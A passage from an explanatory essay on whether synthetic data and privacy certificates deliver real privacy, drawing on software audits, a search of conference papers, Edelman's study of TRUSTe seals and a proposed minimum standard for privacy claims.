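Developers have been slow to repair these faults. In February 2024, Annamalai and colleagues reported the faults they had found. By May, Hazy had added a warning for users, but both faults were still in the latest version of Synthcity's DPWGAN. Ganev and colleagues reported the PATE-GAN faults in June 2024, and nobody had fixed any of them by February 2025. Users were downloading Synthcity and SmartNoise, another affected library, more than 4,500 times a month each.

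A correct program can also leave buyers with the wrong impression. Maurya and Priyanshu (2025), in *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, attacked a public set of synthetic financial documents with a stated ε of 8, generated by a language model fine-tuned on company reports to the US financial regulator. They found distinctive phrases, dates and transactions that they thought someone could link to real companies. They give no leakage rate, and the original reports were public, so this is weak evidence of harm. But the guarantee applied to each document, so a company that had filed several reports had weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

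### What researchers claim

Zhao and colleagues also searched the full text of about 18,200 papers that ICML, NeurIPS and ACL accepted in 2024 and 2025. These are leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The search used lists of phrases:

- A paper used synthetic data if it contained a phrase such as "synthetic dataset" or "LLM-generated data", or a weaker one such as "pseudo-labels" near a word like "samples".
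- It invoked privacy if it contained a term such as "privacy-preserving", "GDPR" or "confidential".
- It offered verification if it mentioned a formal method, such as differential privacy, or an attack, such as membership inference.

At all three conferences, a substantial share of papers using synthetic data invoked privacy without any verification. At ICML in 2025, only a small minority combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. Privacy language was almost universal at NeurIPS, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mostly to the conference's required ethics and reproducibility statements. The NeurIPS figures are therefore weak evidence of what authors believe synthetic data does.

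Zhao and colleagues designed the search to undercount unsupported claims, but it could also overcount them. One of the privacy terms is "anonym" with any ending, which would match the thanks to "anonymous reviewers" in many papers. The verification terms include "epsilon", "delta" and "Laplace", which are common in mathematics unrelated to privacy and would make some papers look better supported than they are. The search is decent evidence that privacy language often appears without a test, but it doesn't reliably show how many authors rely on synthetic data for privacy.

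Papers that openly claim privacy are stronger evidence. Ganev and De Cristofaro list several recent generators, published at top machine-learning conferences, whose privacy claims rest only on the distance from synthetic records to the closest real record.

### Do certificates hide the gaps?

Critics worry that certificates keep buyers from noticing these gaps, which would matter less if buyers knew about them. Buyers may assume a certificate covers more than it checks, or they may stop investigating once they see one. The makers who seek certificates may also be the ones with something to hide. Each of these problems would show up in different evidence.

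There is some direct evidence that people read more into certification than it covers. Zhao and colleagues, who criticize exaggerated privacy claims, describe Syntho's privacy guarantee as "audited" in their summary table. But their own appendix says that SAS experts approved the quality of the synthetic data for building models, and that there was no formal mention of a privacy audit. If specialists can make this mistake, a hospital's purchasing department easily could. MOSTLY AI's security certificates could be misread in a similar way, since they cover how the company handles data, not what its synthetic data reveals. Neither vendor survey asked buyers what they thought a certificate covered, so these examples don't show how common the mistake is.

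It is harder to show that certificates reduce scrutiny. That would require comparing how closely buyers or regulators examine certified and uncertified data, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ganev and De Cristofaro did. Zhao and colleagues argue that people now treat a clean test result as settling the question of privacy, when they should treat it as provisional. They note that conference rules don't specify what evidence authors need for a privacy claim about synthetic data, so a paper can meet the rules without any. This shows that scrutiny is low, but not that certificates lowered it.

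The NIST competition is a partial counterexample to the idea that certificates hide gaps. Annamalai and colleagues chose its entries partly because experts had verified them, so the official approval attracted further scrutiny, though only about six years after the competition.

### Evidence from website seals

The best evidence about who seeks certificates comes from website privacy seals. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than sites without them.

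His starting point is Bayes' rule. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If a seal is easy to get, untrustworthy sites may want it more, because they have more to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, gave each one a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads on test computers to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The difference remained when he allowed for each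 site's popularity and type. The seal of a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, was a weak but real sign of quality.

TRUSTe's enforcement helps explain the result. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. It also earned its income from the companies it certified, so stricter rules would have cost it money.

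TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send junk mail. One weakness of his measure is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The seal was a poor guide, but it was far from proof of bad intentions, since nearly 95 percent of the certified sites were fine.

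In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, so a certificate can displace official checks as well as a buyer's own. After complaints in 2004, the seal provider TRUSTe cleared a company called Gratis Internet. But New York's attorney general later sued the company, and the case revealed that it had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

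Edelman's reasoning applies to synthetic data more readily than his numbers do. Suppose 20 percent of medical datasets on the market leak badly, and 60 percent of those display a certificate, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Then a third of certified datasets leak badly, so a certified dataset is more likely to leak than an average one. Suppose instead that the certifier runs attacks that only 5 percent of leaky datasets survive, while 30 percent of the others still carry the certificate. Then only 4 percent of certified datasets leak badly. Anyone can write a certificate like the one Witness Data Factory issued to itself, so nothing stops careless makers from displaying one.

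It is still unclear whether careless makers of synthetic data seek certificates more often. Aindo, which has the Europrivacy seal, is one of the five companies that Ganev and De Cristofaro list as lacking differential privacy, but one company can't show a pattern. The vendor surveys can't answer the question either, because they relied on published claims. A proper test would follow Edelman's design by running the same attacks on data from certified and uncertified vendors and comparing how much information leaks from each group.

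Edelman also explains how worthless seals can survive. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and visitors who learn slowly may keep trusting a seal after its quality falls. Buyers of synthetic data could learn even more slowly, because a leak of a hospital's data harms the patients, and the buyer may never find out.

### Privacy washing and consent

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre for computer science, addressed "privacy washing", the use of privacy technology to look protective without offering much protection. According to Zhao and colleagues, the seminar's report warned that synthetic data is especially open to this because a maker can claim privacy while hiding how its product works and how it was checked. De Cristofaro was an author of that report, the vendor survey and two of the software audits, so the warning doesn't independently confirm what the survey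 and those audits found.

Companies normally need people's consent before using their personal data for a new purpose. Whitney and Norman, who named diversity-washing, describe how a company may skip this step if it treats synthetic data as unconnected to anyone, even though the generator learned from real people. The hospital's 10,000 patients may have agreed to treatment and medical research but never to a commercial diagnostic model. A certificate that describes the data as containing no real patients suggests that no one's consent is needed. Zhao and colleagues point out that where the law also treats synthetic data as non-personal, patients lose their rights to see, correct or delete it.

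### Replies from defenders of synthetic data

Defenders of synthetic data can reply that it reduces exposure of real records even without proof of privacy. A programmer who tests hospital software on synthetic patient records never sees real ones, and a thief who steals her laptop doesn't get any either. Zhao and colleagues accept this use and object only when people treat it as evidence of privacy.

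How far the reply holds depends on what the hospital would have done otherwise. If it would have sent the company its real records with the names removed, synthetic records are probably safer for most patients, though not always for the Texas outliers. If it would have sent nothing, any leak is an added risk. The risk also depends on the method. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) compared four ways of training models on synthetic data without differential privacy and reached very different conclusions about them. Knowing only that data is synthetic therefore isn't enough to tell how much the risk has fallen.

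Clear disclosure, another proposed alternative to audits and proofs, works only if someone acts on it. It did help the software audits. Researchers could trace the PATE-GAN faults to individual lines of code only because the developers had published the code, and Ganev and De Cristofaro could compare vendors because most of them describe their tests. But the PATE-GAN faults remained for months after the researchers had told the developers about them.

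Required disclosures can also be too vague to use. Orr's opinion article *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) criticises the summaries that AI developers have published under California's law. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A patient couldn't tell from this whether her records had contributed. Zhao and colleagues partly agree with the case for disclosure but argue that it can't establish which risks have fallen or by how much.

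### A minimum standard for privacy claims

Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise that they call the Minimum Privacy Claim Standard. Authors first state whether they use synthetic data simply to reduce risk or as evidence of privacy. Those who only want to reduce risk don't have to justify anything further. Those who claim privacy have to meet three conditions:

1. **Threat model.** They state which attacker and which kind of inference the claim covers.
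2. **Scope.** They state which risks they have addressed and which remain.
3. **Evidence.** They provide at least one kind of support, such as differential privacy with a stated ε, an audit that attempts to infer private facts, or risk figures broken down by group.

The standard is for research papers, but a certificate could follow it too. If the hospital's certificate described its 10,000 records as "certified synthetic and privacy-preserving", it would claim privacy without meeting any of the conditions. The table gives wording that would meet them, assuming the hospital used the method with 50 noisy tables at ε = 1.

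| Condition | What the hospital's certificate could state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the released file, any outside data and unlimited computing power, and wants to learn whether a patient's record was used or what was in it. |
| Scope | The guarantee covers one row per patient in this release. Refitting the generator to the same files would weaken it. It doesn't cover conclusions about groups, or facts about a patient in a relative's record. |
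| Evidence | ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, where neighbouring datasets differ by removing one patient. The certificate lists the 50 tables, the software and its version, and the result of an audit with 1,000 planted records. |

The company could check most of this itself or pay someone else to, and a false statement would be easier to challenge than the claim "privacy-preserving". Witness Data Factory's certificate would partly meet the standard, because its ε = 8 is evidence about the clinical notes but not about the tables.

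However, one kind of evidence is not enough. A hospital that used any of the six faulty PATE-GAN programs could describe its attacker and scope, state ε = 1, and meet all three conditions while its data leaked more than it claimed. An audit that tried only a weak attack would also meet them. The hospital's certificate should therefore include both a proof and a test of the software, which is why the table includes planted records and a version number. A later audit may find a fault in the software, and the version number would let buyers check whether their data was affected.

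A maker can also avoid the conditions by stating that it doesn't claim the records are anonymous. The hospital could say this and explain that it uses synthetic records to limit how many people handle patient files. That would be honest and might be enough for testing software. But in Europe the hospital would have no evidence for treating the rows as anonymous, so it would need a legal basis for sending them to the company, just as it would for real patient records.
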